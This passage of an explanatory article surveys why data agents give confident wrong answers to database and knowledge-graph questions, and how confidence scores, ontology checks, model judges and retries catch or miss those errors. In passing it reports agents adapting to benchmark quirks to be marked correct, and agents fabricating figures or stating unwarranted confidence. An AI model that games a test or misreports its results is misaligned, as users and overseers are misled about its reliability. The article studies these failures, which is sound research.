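The answer key can also be too narrow. In SimpleQuestions, another Freebase test set, a question may ask for a film by a certain director when the key lists only the film the annotator had in mind. On questions with more than 100 possible answers, the agent gave the expected answer 9.0% of the time and a valid answer 80.8% of the time.

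These findings make the counts of errors by step less reliable. Shim and colleagues don't report checking GrailQA's gold answers, so some of the errors they sorted may have been correct answers. Ma and colleagues were more careful, with two of them independently solving every question and testing every scoring script, though they accept that some questions may still be ambiguous. But their instructions required GPT-5 to find at least one fault in every failure, so it could not attribute a failure to a wrong gold answer.

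### Scores on corrected and newer benchmarks

The table gives some of the highest scores from these studies. The studies come from different years and use different rules, so the scores don't form a ranking.

| Benchmark | System or model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 100 corrected questions | CHESS and GenaSQL | 81% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | ProSPy with Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% |
| Data Agent Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | 57% |
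| CWQ | Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent with GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.6% |
| STaRK, products | GPT-6 Astra | 79.4% |
| STaRK, research papers | GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% |
| STaRK, biomedical facts | GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |

ProSPy scored 60.5% on Spider 2.0-Snow, far below QUVI's 94.15%. The Spider 2.0 team updated its gold queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had copied them for their audit, so their 62.8% figure may no longer apply.

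A very high score on a faulty test can also mean that a system has adapted to the test's quirks. In seven of the Spider questions that Jin and Zhu examined, an agent had to delete quotation marks from its results to be marked correct, although the questions didn't include this instruction.

Newer models still make a large difference on some tasks. On STaRK's product requests, Bai and colleagues measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Luna and 79.4% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. On STaRK's requests for research papers, Luna scored 88.0% and Astra scored less than four points higher.

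A single average can hide even wider differences between databases. On the Data Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 was correct in 93% of attempts on the book reviews and in every attempt on one set of stock market questions. It got none right on the patents, where dates appear in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019".

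## Why the wrong answer sounds certain, compared with fabrication

An agent that sums `billed` and reports "Acme Ltd has paid 170" sounds just as sure as one that sums `received` and reports 150. In a sense its confidence is justified, because the query ran without an error, the database added 120 and 50 correctly, and the agent copied the total exactly. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it took "paid" to mean `billed`, and the answer doesn't mention that choice.

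The agent may therefore be right to be confident that its query returned 170, but wrong to be confident that the query answers the user's question. "Acme Ltd has paid 170" expresses both kinds of confidence. Even if the agent hesitated between the two columns, nothing in the result will prompt it to reconsider, because it would see the same 170 however carefully it had chosen the column.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The agent accurately counts the rows whose location column names the state and gets 2, but the right answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state only at the start of each site's identifier.

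Using tools can also change a model's stated confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, rate its confidence, and compared the ratings on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence was 88% without tools and 95% after training with a search tool. On a set of competition maths problems, training with a Python interpreter lowered its confidence from 97% to 87%.

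Xuan and colleagues group SQL with Python because both give exact feedback, but they didn't test SQL. The grouping is doubtful for grounded errors. Running a program can expose a mistake in a calculation, but a query runs without error whether it sums `billed` or `received`. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, suggests that the effect of search depends on the task, and cites earlier work in which search made stated confidence more accurate.

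### Four differences from fabrication

| | Fabrication | Grounded error |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Less often once a model learns to look things up | Still common when the agent has the data |
| Repeated attempts | Often give different answers | Often give the same wrong answer |
| What it leaves to inspect | No query or data behind the claim | A working query and the rows it returned |
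| What corrects it | Consulting the data | A missing definition or value, or a better query |

The best evidence on how often models fabricate comes from text search, not databases. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) took 200 questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all five attempts without tools, then counted how often it gave a confident wrong answer. The tool was mainly Wikipedia search.

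| Set-up | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No tools | 62% |
| Tools, without training in their use | 41% |
| Tools, trained with an existing method | 24% |
| Tools, trained with the researchers' own method | 9% |

The fall is large, but it doesn't measure fabrication alone. Some of the remaining 9% may be grounded errors, in which the model searched and then misread an article. The count also doesn't separate the other questions into those the model answered correctly and those it declined.

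Agents make grounded errors even when they have the right database. In the latest runs by Venkat and Anjali, GPT-5.1 got 17.5% of BIRD questions and 7.4% of the easier Spider questions wrong. They write that a model "rarely invents the number" and more often chooses the wrong column, relationship or definition. They give no count for this, but it fits evidence from AI-written research papers, where most unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place.

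Software can also detect fabrication more easily. If an agent invents 200, its log contains no query, but if it reports 170, the log contains a complete query and a matching result. Someone who knows the supplier's books could see in seconds that `SUM(billed)` is the wrong calculation, but anyone who checks only that the answer has a query behind it will find no problem.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, trained a classifier called Sentinel to judge from an agent's log whether it had correctly answered a question about anonymised intensive-care records. They report its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sentinel scored 0.92 on two small models, whose logs were full of database errors and hasty fabrications, but only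 0.76 on GPT-4o, whose failures looked much like its successes. Song and colleagues warn that the signal may weaken as agents improve and their failures leave fewer signs in the logs.

The two errors also need different corrections. An agent that fabricates an answer needs to query the data. An agent that reports 170 has already done so and will get 170 again if it repeats the query, so it needs information it didn't have, such as the list of department names that the models lacked in the people-search tests by Li and colleagues.

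Venkat and Anjali describe a similar case from their own system. When asked how much water an organisation had used, the system used the storage reports and gave the weight of products that list water as an ingredient. After an expert defined "usage", it used the records of products staff had issued and calculated the weight of the water in those products.

### When every attempt makes the same choice

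A common way to detect fabrication is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Models generate words partly at random, so a model that hasn't learned a figure will often produce a different one each time.

One measure of this is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning. For database questions, it can group them by the result each query returned. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. It is zero when every answer is the same and highest when they all differ. The table shows five attempts at the Acme question by three imaginary agents.

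| What the agent does | Five answers | Entropy, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a figure | 200, 140, 260, 180, 90 | 100% |
| Wavers between the two columns | 150, 170, 150, 150, 170 | 42% |
| Always takes "paid" to mean `billed` | 170, 170, 170, 170, 170 | 0% |

The method exposes the first agent and casts some doubt on the second, but makes the third look completely reliable. Agreement shows only that the agent reads the question the same way each time, which may be the wrong way. The method can also miss some fabrications, because a model that learned a false fact in training may repeat it every time.

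Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer each question five times, showed the user the first answer, and counted how many of the five results, including the first, matched it. The table gives the number of right and wrong answers at each level of agreement.

| Matching results | BIRD: right | BIRD: wrong | Spider: right | Spider: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 970 | 107 | 849 | 40 |
| Three | 95 | 35 | 27 | 7 |
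| One or two, or no result | 110 | 107 | 34 | 26 |

Agreement is a useful sign that an answer is right. On BIRD, answers with four or five matching results were right 90% of the time, compared with 51% for those in the bottom row. But 107 of the 249 wrong BIRD answers and 40 of the 73 wrong Spider answers also had at least four matching results. A company that relied on agreement alone would show all of these wrong answers to users without a warning.

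These counts depend on another model, GPT-5.4, which judged whether each answer was right. Two people checked its judgments on only ten Spider answers and agreed with all ten. Venkat and Anjali founded the company that makes the system they tested, although many of their findings are unfavourable to it.

Comparing answers from different models can help detect errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered each Spider question once, and its result differed from GPT-5.1's in 28% of cases. GPT-5.1 was right in 81% of those cases, compared with 93% overall, so disagreement between the models was a weak sign that GPT-5.1 was wrong.

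Different models can also make the same wrong guess. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, which made 815 tool calls, only 44 of them distinct. Some of this agreement was harmless, because the models had the same tasks and often used the right terms. But every model missed the department names that the service hadn't listed, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

Song and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of words, which needs only one attempt. It was good at identifying questions that the database couldn't answer (AUROC 0.947), but such questions can't lead to grounded errors. It was barely better than chance at separating GPT-4o-mini's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.565).

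The measured gap probably overstates the real difference. The benchmark's unanswerable questions came from about 16 short templates, and a simple program could identify them from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.955.

### When it pays not to answer

An agent can avoid false claims by declining to answer, but a data agent that declined every question would be useless. A simple scoring rule shows when answering is worthwhile. The agent gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −*c* for a wrong one, where *c* reflects how much harm a wrong answer does.

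If the agent has a chance *p* of being right, its average score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Suppose a wrong figure for Acme Ltd does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Then *c* is 4, and the agent should answer only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. It gains an average of 0.5 points per answer at 90% and loses 0.5 at 70%.

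A test that counts only right answers sets *c* to 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Developers who tune an agent for such a test give it no reason to decline to answer.

Song and colleagues applied the rule to the hospital questions with three different penalties. Their version also gives a point for declining a question that the database can't answer. About 3% of the questions were unanswerable, so an agent that declined every question would score 0.03.

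| Penalty *c* | Chance of being right needed to answer | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with Sentinel | Refusing every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

By itself, GPT-4o answered 84% of the questions, and 46% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 4, it lost an average of 1.3 points per answer. Sentinel withheld answers that looked unreliable. With a penalty of 1, this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 54% to 69%, and GPT-4o still answered 55% of the questions. With the higher penalties, Sentinel withheld almost all answers. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably meet the 80% threshold more often.

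The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is calibrated, meaning that answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. The confidence score that Venkat and Anjali's company had designed was not calibrated. In their first BIRD run, answers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 62.5% of the time. With *c* at 4, an agent that relied on those scores would predict a gain from each answer but lose 0.875 points on average.

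Developers can correct such scores by comparing them with the agent's past results. Before this correction, GPT-4o-mini's answers that Sentinel scored above 0.9 were right 71% of the time. After Song and colleagues adjusted the scores using a separate set of questions, the scores matched the agent's accuracy much better. The adjustment can't make the answers more reliable, though. Only three of GPT-4o's answers to 2,101 test questions had an adjusted score above 0.9.

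*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier research in which simply rescaling the probabilities a model assigned to its own SQL gave better confidence estimates than prompting the model to check its work.

### Caveats that agents leave out

An agent can answer and state the assumption behind its figure instead of declining. "Acme Ltd has paid 170, counting the amounts billed" would let anyone at the supplier see the mistake, while a general warning such as "This figure may be incomplete" would not. Agents often hedge after an empty result, but they have no obvious reason to hedge when the result is a normal-looking figure like 170.

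*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) tests whether agents mention the problems that matter when they prepare raw data files for analysis. This task differs from querying a database but carries similar risks. One file lists the companies in the S&P 500 share index on each date, with all their ticker symbols in a single column. An agent that read only the first symbol in each row would produce a tidy table of returns for one company at a time instead of the whole index.

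In Chen and Arifuzzaman's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 by itself mentioned 74% of the problems it was supposed to report. When they added a planning step before the work and a checking step after it, without telling the model which problems to expect, the rate rose to 90%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 85% without these steps. Haiku could evidently recognise many of the problems it had failed to mention.

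The models noticed some types of problem far more often than others. Without the added steps, Sonnet mentioned every problem with units and Haiku missed only one of 19. When a file's format didn't match its documentation, Sonnet missed the problem in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in all 18. Mixed-up units are a familiar problem in any data work, whereas a mismatch between a file and its documentation is specific to one dataset. If that explains the difference, agents will tend to leave out the caveats that would expose a misunderstood column like `billed`.

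The software looked for caveats by matching keywords, so it could miss one that was worded unusually or credit the agent for one it had not really understood. The added steps also did not improve the results of two weaker models from OpenAI and Google.

### Whether users notice

When a wrong answer comes without a useful caveat, the user has to find the error. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote queries they could read and edit. Everyone did the same 12 tasks and had hints about which columns to use.

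The people with the tool took about 31% less time per task but submitted right answers only 46% of the time, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With so few people, the accuracy gap could be due to chance, and part of it came from one session in which the tool kept timing out.

Of the 65 wrong answers from people using the tool, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For example, one task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query with the pattern `'%Adam%'`, which also matches surnames such as Adams, so they got 39 instead of 21. They could all read the SQL, and 39 is a plausible count.

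Users' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 people thinking aloud. People using the tool said something positive, such as that a query looked good, during 23 tasks and got ten of them wrong. People writing their own SQL did so during 75 tasks and got 26 wrong. Some of these remarks may have been about an intermediate step rather than the final answer. Confusion was more informative. Tool users got 31% of tasks right when they sounded confused and 67% when they didn't, although only four of the 11 recordings were of tool users.

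A manager who can't read SQL has even less basis for judging the answer, but better explanations of the query may help. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study of 30 people that compared three tools for checking and repairing queries. People completed 85% of the tasks correctly with SQLucid, which explains a query in plain English and highlights how the question maps to it, compared with 56% and 67% with the other two.

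## Which checks catch these errors

Software can check an agent's work before the user sees the answer. Each kind of check compares different things, so even a well-built one can't detect some errors. The table lists five kinds of check, with examples from the question of how much Acme Ltd has paid.

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Does the query run? | Sums `paid`, a column that doesn't exist | Looks for "ACME": nothing |
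| Does it return anything? | Looks for "ACME": nothing | Picks Acme Inc.: 300 |
| Does it fit the schema or ontology? | Joins shipments to customers instead of orders | Sums `billed`: 170 |
| Does it fit the question? | Sums `billed`: 170 | Gets 150 but reports 105 |
| Does the answer fit the result? | Gets 150 but reports 105 | Gets 170 and reports 170 |

Some systems use several checks in a row. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) describes one that puts each query through ten stages of fixed rules and then runs it. If the query works, a language model reads the question, the query and the first few rows, and decides whether the result answers the question.

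### Errors that show up when the query runs

Database error messages expose few of the mistakes that models make. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang et al., 2026) examined the queries that GPT-4o wrote for BIRD and found that only about 3% of the wrong ones failed to run. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested whether queries that run and return rows are more likely to be correct. On 800 BIRD questions, this signal had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, because wrong queries usually ran and returned rows too.

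Empty results are a better warning, but good systems produce few of them. *SQLens* checks for filters that match nothing. Queries flagged this way were wrong 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which of three systems wrote them. The check caught 47% of the weakest system's errors, but only 8% and 11% of the other two systems'. It can also raise a false alarm when the correct answer is "none".

Fixing a query that returns an empty result can leave a less visible mistake in place. In an example from *SQLens*, a user asks how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The query returns 0 because it filters on `jesenik` and `Female`, neither of which matches the stored values. With both values corrected, it returns 23 instead of 26 because it also wrongly matches clients' numbers to account numbers. Since 23 looks normal, nothing in the result would prompt the agent to look for this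 second mistake.

### Checking a query against an ontology

An ontology check tests whether a query is consistent with the graph's ontology. Suppose the ontology states that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. If an agent is asked when Dublin was founded and looks up the city's birth date, the check flags the query. But if the agent is asked who founded Dublin and looks for people born there, the wrong query passes, because people can be born in cities.

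*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of such checks. Agents running on seven models, from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to small open ones, answered 210 questions about UniProt, a public knowledge graph of proteins. Each model tried every question three times, giving 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 contained a query that software could check, and 15.5% of those were wrong.

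The researchers compared ontologies from three sources. UniProt's experts had published one. A program derived another from the data by recording which kinds of things each relation connects at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rest from a summary of the data, in some cases with the names masked so that it couldn't recall UniProt's ontology.

Two other checks needed no ontology. One flagged any query that returned no rows. The other used a language model as a judge, which read the question, query, results and answer. For the agents' answers, the judge was the same model that had written them.

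The researchers also ran the checks on artificial faults, which they created by altering correct queries in ways that changed the answer. The test set had 9,753 of these faults and 3,630 correct queries, but the judge evaluated only a subset.

| Check | Agents' wrong answers caught | Agents' correct answers flagged | Artificial faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
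| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Ontologies written by Claude, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55–56% | 1% |
| Model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 98–99% | 11–12% |

The check for empty results caught 79.2% of the artificial faults but only 2.5% of the agents' wrong answers. Most of the artificial faults were invented identifiers or terms of the wrong type, which usually return nothing. The agents' wrong answers almost always came with plausible rows, probably because an agent that gets no rows tries something else before it answers. A developer who tested this check only on artificial faults would greatly overestimate how many of an agent's wrong answers it catches.

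The ontology checks did worst on faults that leave a query looking normal. The researchers replaced some constants with others of the same type, as if an agent had picked Acme Inc. instead of Acme Ltd. Checks against the published ontology caught 3% of these faults, and checks against the ontology derived from the data caught 6%. Neither caught any of the 245 faults that changed a query's meaning, such as replacing `COUNT` with `COUNT DISTINCT`.

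Two people examined 64 wrong answers that agents gave on four graphs, including UniProt, and that no check had flagged. They agreed on the cause of 41. In 21 of those, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had the wrong filter or scope. Checking against even a perfect ontology would miss most of these errors, because an ontology describes which facts can exist, not which ones the user asked for.

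Ontologies written by a model can also vary a great deal in how many errors they catch. Claude wrote three from the same unmasked summary. Two of them caught 7% and 9% of the agents' wrong answers, while the third caught 43% but also flagged 24% of the correct ones.

### Ontologies that contradict their own data

Checking against UniProt's published ontology flagged about one correct answer in six, partly because the ontology doesn't match UniProt's data. It declares that values of the property `maximum` are floating-point numbers, but all 139 are integers. It also allows only one value for each of five other properties, yet nearly 4,000 entries and citations have two.

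Other graphs have similar problems. The published ontology of Rhea, a graph of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that the graph's data uses at least 15,000 times each. A check for undeclared properties will flag any correct query that uses one of them. In a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94% of the triples use an identifier different from the ontology's, mostly because someone had renamed a term. Checks against that graph's published ontology flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers from each of the six models that gave enough to measure. After an expert spent three hours matching the names, the false alarm rate rose to between 70% and 85%, possibly because more of the ontology's rules then applied.

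The two annotators also examined 32 false alarms from the published ontologies and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of those 28, the ontology didn't declare a term that the query used. The other 11 came from a closed-world reading of the ontology, which treats missing information as a violation. For example, the check flags someone whose record includes a birth date but doesn't state that they are a person.

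A check based on the data avoids many of these false alarms because it accepts any pattern that occurs often enough. But it will also accept a mistake that the graph's contributors have made repeatedly. Its score on the artificial faults is inflated, because the researchers created many of them from the same summary of the data that the check uses.

### How many flags are right

Whether a check's flag is worth acting on depends on how often the agent is wrong. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and *f* is the share of correct answers that it flags, then the share of flagged answers that are wrong is *wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

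Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 250 are wrong. With the rates for the agents' answers on UniProt, each check would do the following:

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 6 | 1 | 89% |
| Published ontology | 47 | 126 | 27% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 21 | 26 | 44% |
| Model judge | 101 | 122 | 45% |

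The published ontology's flags would be right only slightly more often than random flagging, which would be right 25% of the time. The ontology would also miss 203 of the 250 wrong answers. In the study itself, where 15.5% of the checked answers were wrong, the ontology's flags were right 17% of the time and the judge's flags were right 31% of the time.

Google requires code-checking tools to keep false alarms below about 10% so that people continue to trust them. The judge and every ontology check exceeded that limit.

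The same checks look better when an agent is usually wrong, because even random flags then fall mostly on wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 12% right on a harder set of human-written questions about UniProt. Flags based on the published ontology still fell on wrong answers about nine percentage points more often than random flags did.

### Asking a model whether the query fits the question

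A check can catch an agent that sums `billed` for a question about payments only if it compares the query with the question, usually by using another language model. Even if that model judged perfectly, it would need to know what the supplier means by "paid". If nobody has written that down, the model has to guess, as the agent did.

In 2025, Liu, Shen and colleagues had six models judge whether each of the roughly 2,000 queries in their set of SQL errors was correct. The models were right 75% of the time on average. GPT-4o flagged 85% of the wrong queries, but also nearly a third of the correct ones. The models were much worse at naming subtle faults. None identified a wrong type of join, and the best recognised only 7% of the mistakes with `DISTINCT`.

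A much newer model still misses many wrong answers that come from a database. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge a small Qwen model's answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. The Qwen model had used SQL to help answer the questions and was right 52.6% of the time. The table shows how Claude's judgments changed with the information it had.

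| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 46.6% |
| The same, plus search results, the query and its result | 26.0% |
| Question, answer and the correct answer | 0.8% |

Seeing the query let Claude notice when the agent had calculated a mean instead of a median, or used a loose filter that mixed lead-free cells with cells containing lead. But Claude rejected 24.2% of the correct answers. These rejections nearly offset the wrong answers it accepted, so its estimate of the system's accuracy, 52.2%, was almost exactly right. A company that looked only at this estimate would think the judge far more reliable than it was.

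Given only the question and answer, Claude accepted just 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that had searched the text of research papers. Wrong answers from a database were evidently more convincing.

Showing a judge the result can also cause errors. According to *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), judges that saw the returned rows applied requirements that weren't in their instructions, and hiding the rows fixed this. This doesn't necessarily contradict Han and colleagues. Their judge received the query and the result together, so the improvement may have come from the query.

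Two judges can be better than one if they make different mistakes. Richardson had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimate whether queries written by GPT-4o-mini were correct. Each had an AUROC of about 0.77, and combining their estimates raised it to 0.82. However, *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* reports that a panel works only if each member's estimates are well calibrated.

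Of the 27% of answers that the combined judges were most confident in, 24% were still wrong. GPT-4o-mini got only 45% of all the questions right, so a better agent would leave fewer errors for the judges to miss.

A company can also train a smaller model as a checker. Richardson's trained checkers scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases used in their training, but only about 0.66 on new ones. A trained checker could suit a company that always uses the same database and can label enough examples.

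False alarms are hard to measure when the reference queries are unreliable. *TraceSQL* (2026) ran two trained checkers on BIRD's 1,534 reference queries, and the checkers accepted only 60% and 63% of them. Some of the rejections were probably justified, since audits of part of BIRD found faults in a third to half of the examples checked.

Judges may also report faults that aren't there. In a small test described in *I-Rex* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro checked two SQL queries with planted bugs, and they mentioned irrelevant bugs in almost every conversation. They found nearly all the planted bugs when told to expect them, but without that hint, GPT-5.4 found both bugs in one of the queries in only two of five attempts.

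### What retries fix and what they break

After a check flags an answer, the system usually asks the agent to try again. This is worthwhile only if the agent fixes more answers than it spoils. Orzechowski and colleagues allowed one retry, with the same tools as before. The table compares the published ontology with the model judge. The numbers of flagged answers are approximate because they are calculated from the study's percentages.

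| | Published ontology | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 99 | 211 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 28 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 480 | 463 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 5 | 83 |
| Net change | +23 | −43 |

The judge's flags were nearly twice as likely as the ontology's to mark an actual error, but acting on the judge's flags did harm. More than two-thirds of them fell on correct answers, and the agents made 18% of those answers wrong, compared with 1% of the correct answers that the ontology flagged.

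The study doesn't establish why the agents reacted so differently. One likely reason is that the judge objected in plain language, and an agent may easily be persuaded by an argument its own model produced. But an agent told that the ontology doesn't declare a property has just seen that property return data, so it can ignore the complaint. The 83 may also include retries that failed or ended without an answer, which the researchers counted as wrong.

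Telling the agent exactly which rule it had broken made no clear difference to overall accuracy compared with a general request to re-check. Agents given the specific message fixed more of the flagged wrong answers (28% compared with 20%), but they also changed slightly more correct answers to wrong ones.

Hong and colleagues found that models told to correct a query usually change it, even if it was already right. They trained a detector that caught 76% of GPT-4o's wrong BIRD queries, and 80% of the queries it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o then fixed about 278 of the 516 wrong queries that were flagged. Judging from the published figures, it also broke about 119 of the 128 correct queries flagged by mistake. Accuracy still rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, because the detector flagged four times as many wrong queries as correct ones.

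The same method helped much less on queries from a better system. Accuracy started at 71.4% and rose by less than one point, and the other correction methods tested lowered accuracy.

Self-correction does little to improve accuracy without a reliable check. When Richardson prompted GPT-4o-mini to review and revise its own queries, accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%. The model still reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries.

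*SQLens* combines 14 warning signs of error, nine from the database and five from a language model. One is that a query uses more tables than it needs, which could catch the unnecessary join to shipments that turns Acme Ltd's 150 into 250. But extra tables often don't make the answer wrong, so this sign alone was right only 55% to 74% of the time.

*SQLens* has a model fix one suspected error at a time, then compares the original query with the revised one and keeps the version that fits the question better. On BIRD queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from a simple prompt, asking the model to review its own work fixed 22 queries and broke 21, while *SQLens* fixed 66 and broke 16. Without the final comparison, *SQLens* would have fixed 72 and broken 19, a net gain of 53 queries instead of 50, so that step makes sense mainly where breaking a correct query is especially harmful.

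### Checking the answer and the record behind it

The last check compares the agent's answer with the query's result. A simple program that looks for the answer's numbers in the result would have caught the miscopied totals in the Chicago crime study. It wouldn't catch the error in "Acme Ltd has paid 150, so it owes nothing", because the only number in that sentence is correct.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose auditing the whole record of how an agent reached its answer. They set seven conditions. The record must state the calculation explicitly and contain a query that runs. The query must use only tables and columns that exist, apply the operations the user asked for, and return the same result when run again on the same data. The answer must follow from that result, and a reviewer must be able to inspect the whole record.

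To make this possible, the agent fills in an "execution contract", a short form that records what it intends to calculate. For the Acme question, a simplified one might contain:

```text
Question:  How much has Acme Ltd paid us?
Customer:  C1
Measure:   SUM(orders.received)
Join:      orders.customer = customers.id
Result:    150
```

Software can compare the contract with the query and the final answer. But if the agent has misunderstood "paid", the contract and the query will both contain `billed`, and the software will find no mismatch. The contract is more useful to someone at the supplier, who could spot the wrong measure without reading SQL.

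Dutta and Moharir tried the audit on 100 BIRD questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and three prompts, one of which asked for a contract. The model gave 20 to 24 correct answers with each prompt, and 11 to 13 of those answers failed the audit. This suggests many correct answers came from faulty queries, but the evidence is weak. With so few correct answers, the true failure rates could be anywhere from about 26% to 79%. The software also flagged some valid queries just because they were written differently from the reference query. It also needed a reference query, which a company doesn't have when a user asks a new question.

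### Preventing errors by restricting inputs

A company can avoid some errors by limiting what an agent may put in a query. Chethan's factory agent stopped inventing stations once the software accepted only real identifiers, and listing the allowed departments eliminated the empty results in the people-search tests. Unlike a retry, such a restriction doesn't make the agent reconsider a correct answer.

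The list of allowed terms must be complete, however. An agent limited to the terms declared in Rhea's published ontology could not use four properties that appear throughout the data. Orzechowski and colleagues mention NaVQA, a system that limits agents to ontology terms that have associated data. This prevents empty results, but an agent can still choose a real term with the wrong meaning.

Hong and colleagues wrote fixed rules that, among other things, flag any filter value that isn't stored in the column. The rules never flagged a correct query, but they caught only 6.5% of GPT-4o's incorrect queries on the BIRD benchmark. Restricting what a query can contain would prevent more errors in a database full of obscure codes. A semantic layer can also define "paid", but the agent could still choose the wrong company named Acme or leave out a date filter.

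Putting an ontology in the agent's prompt may also prevent errors. In the UniProt study, agents given the ontology derived from the data were right about two percentage points more often than agents given the published one. But an ontology is less useful as a check when it is also in the prompt. The share of wrong answers that the published ontology caught was 14 percentage points lower when agents had it in the prompt than when they had the derived one, possibly because agents avoid the errors that the ontology rules out and are left mainly with errors that it can't detect.

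Using different ontologies for the prompt and the check brought only small gains. When the prompt used the ontology derived from the data and the check used the published one, a retry raised accuracy on UniProt by an average of one percentage point. On a graph of company data, the same setup lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8, by nearly four points.
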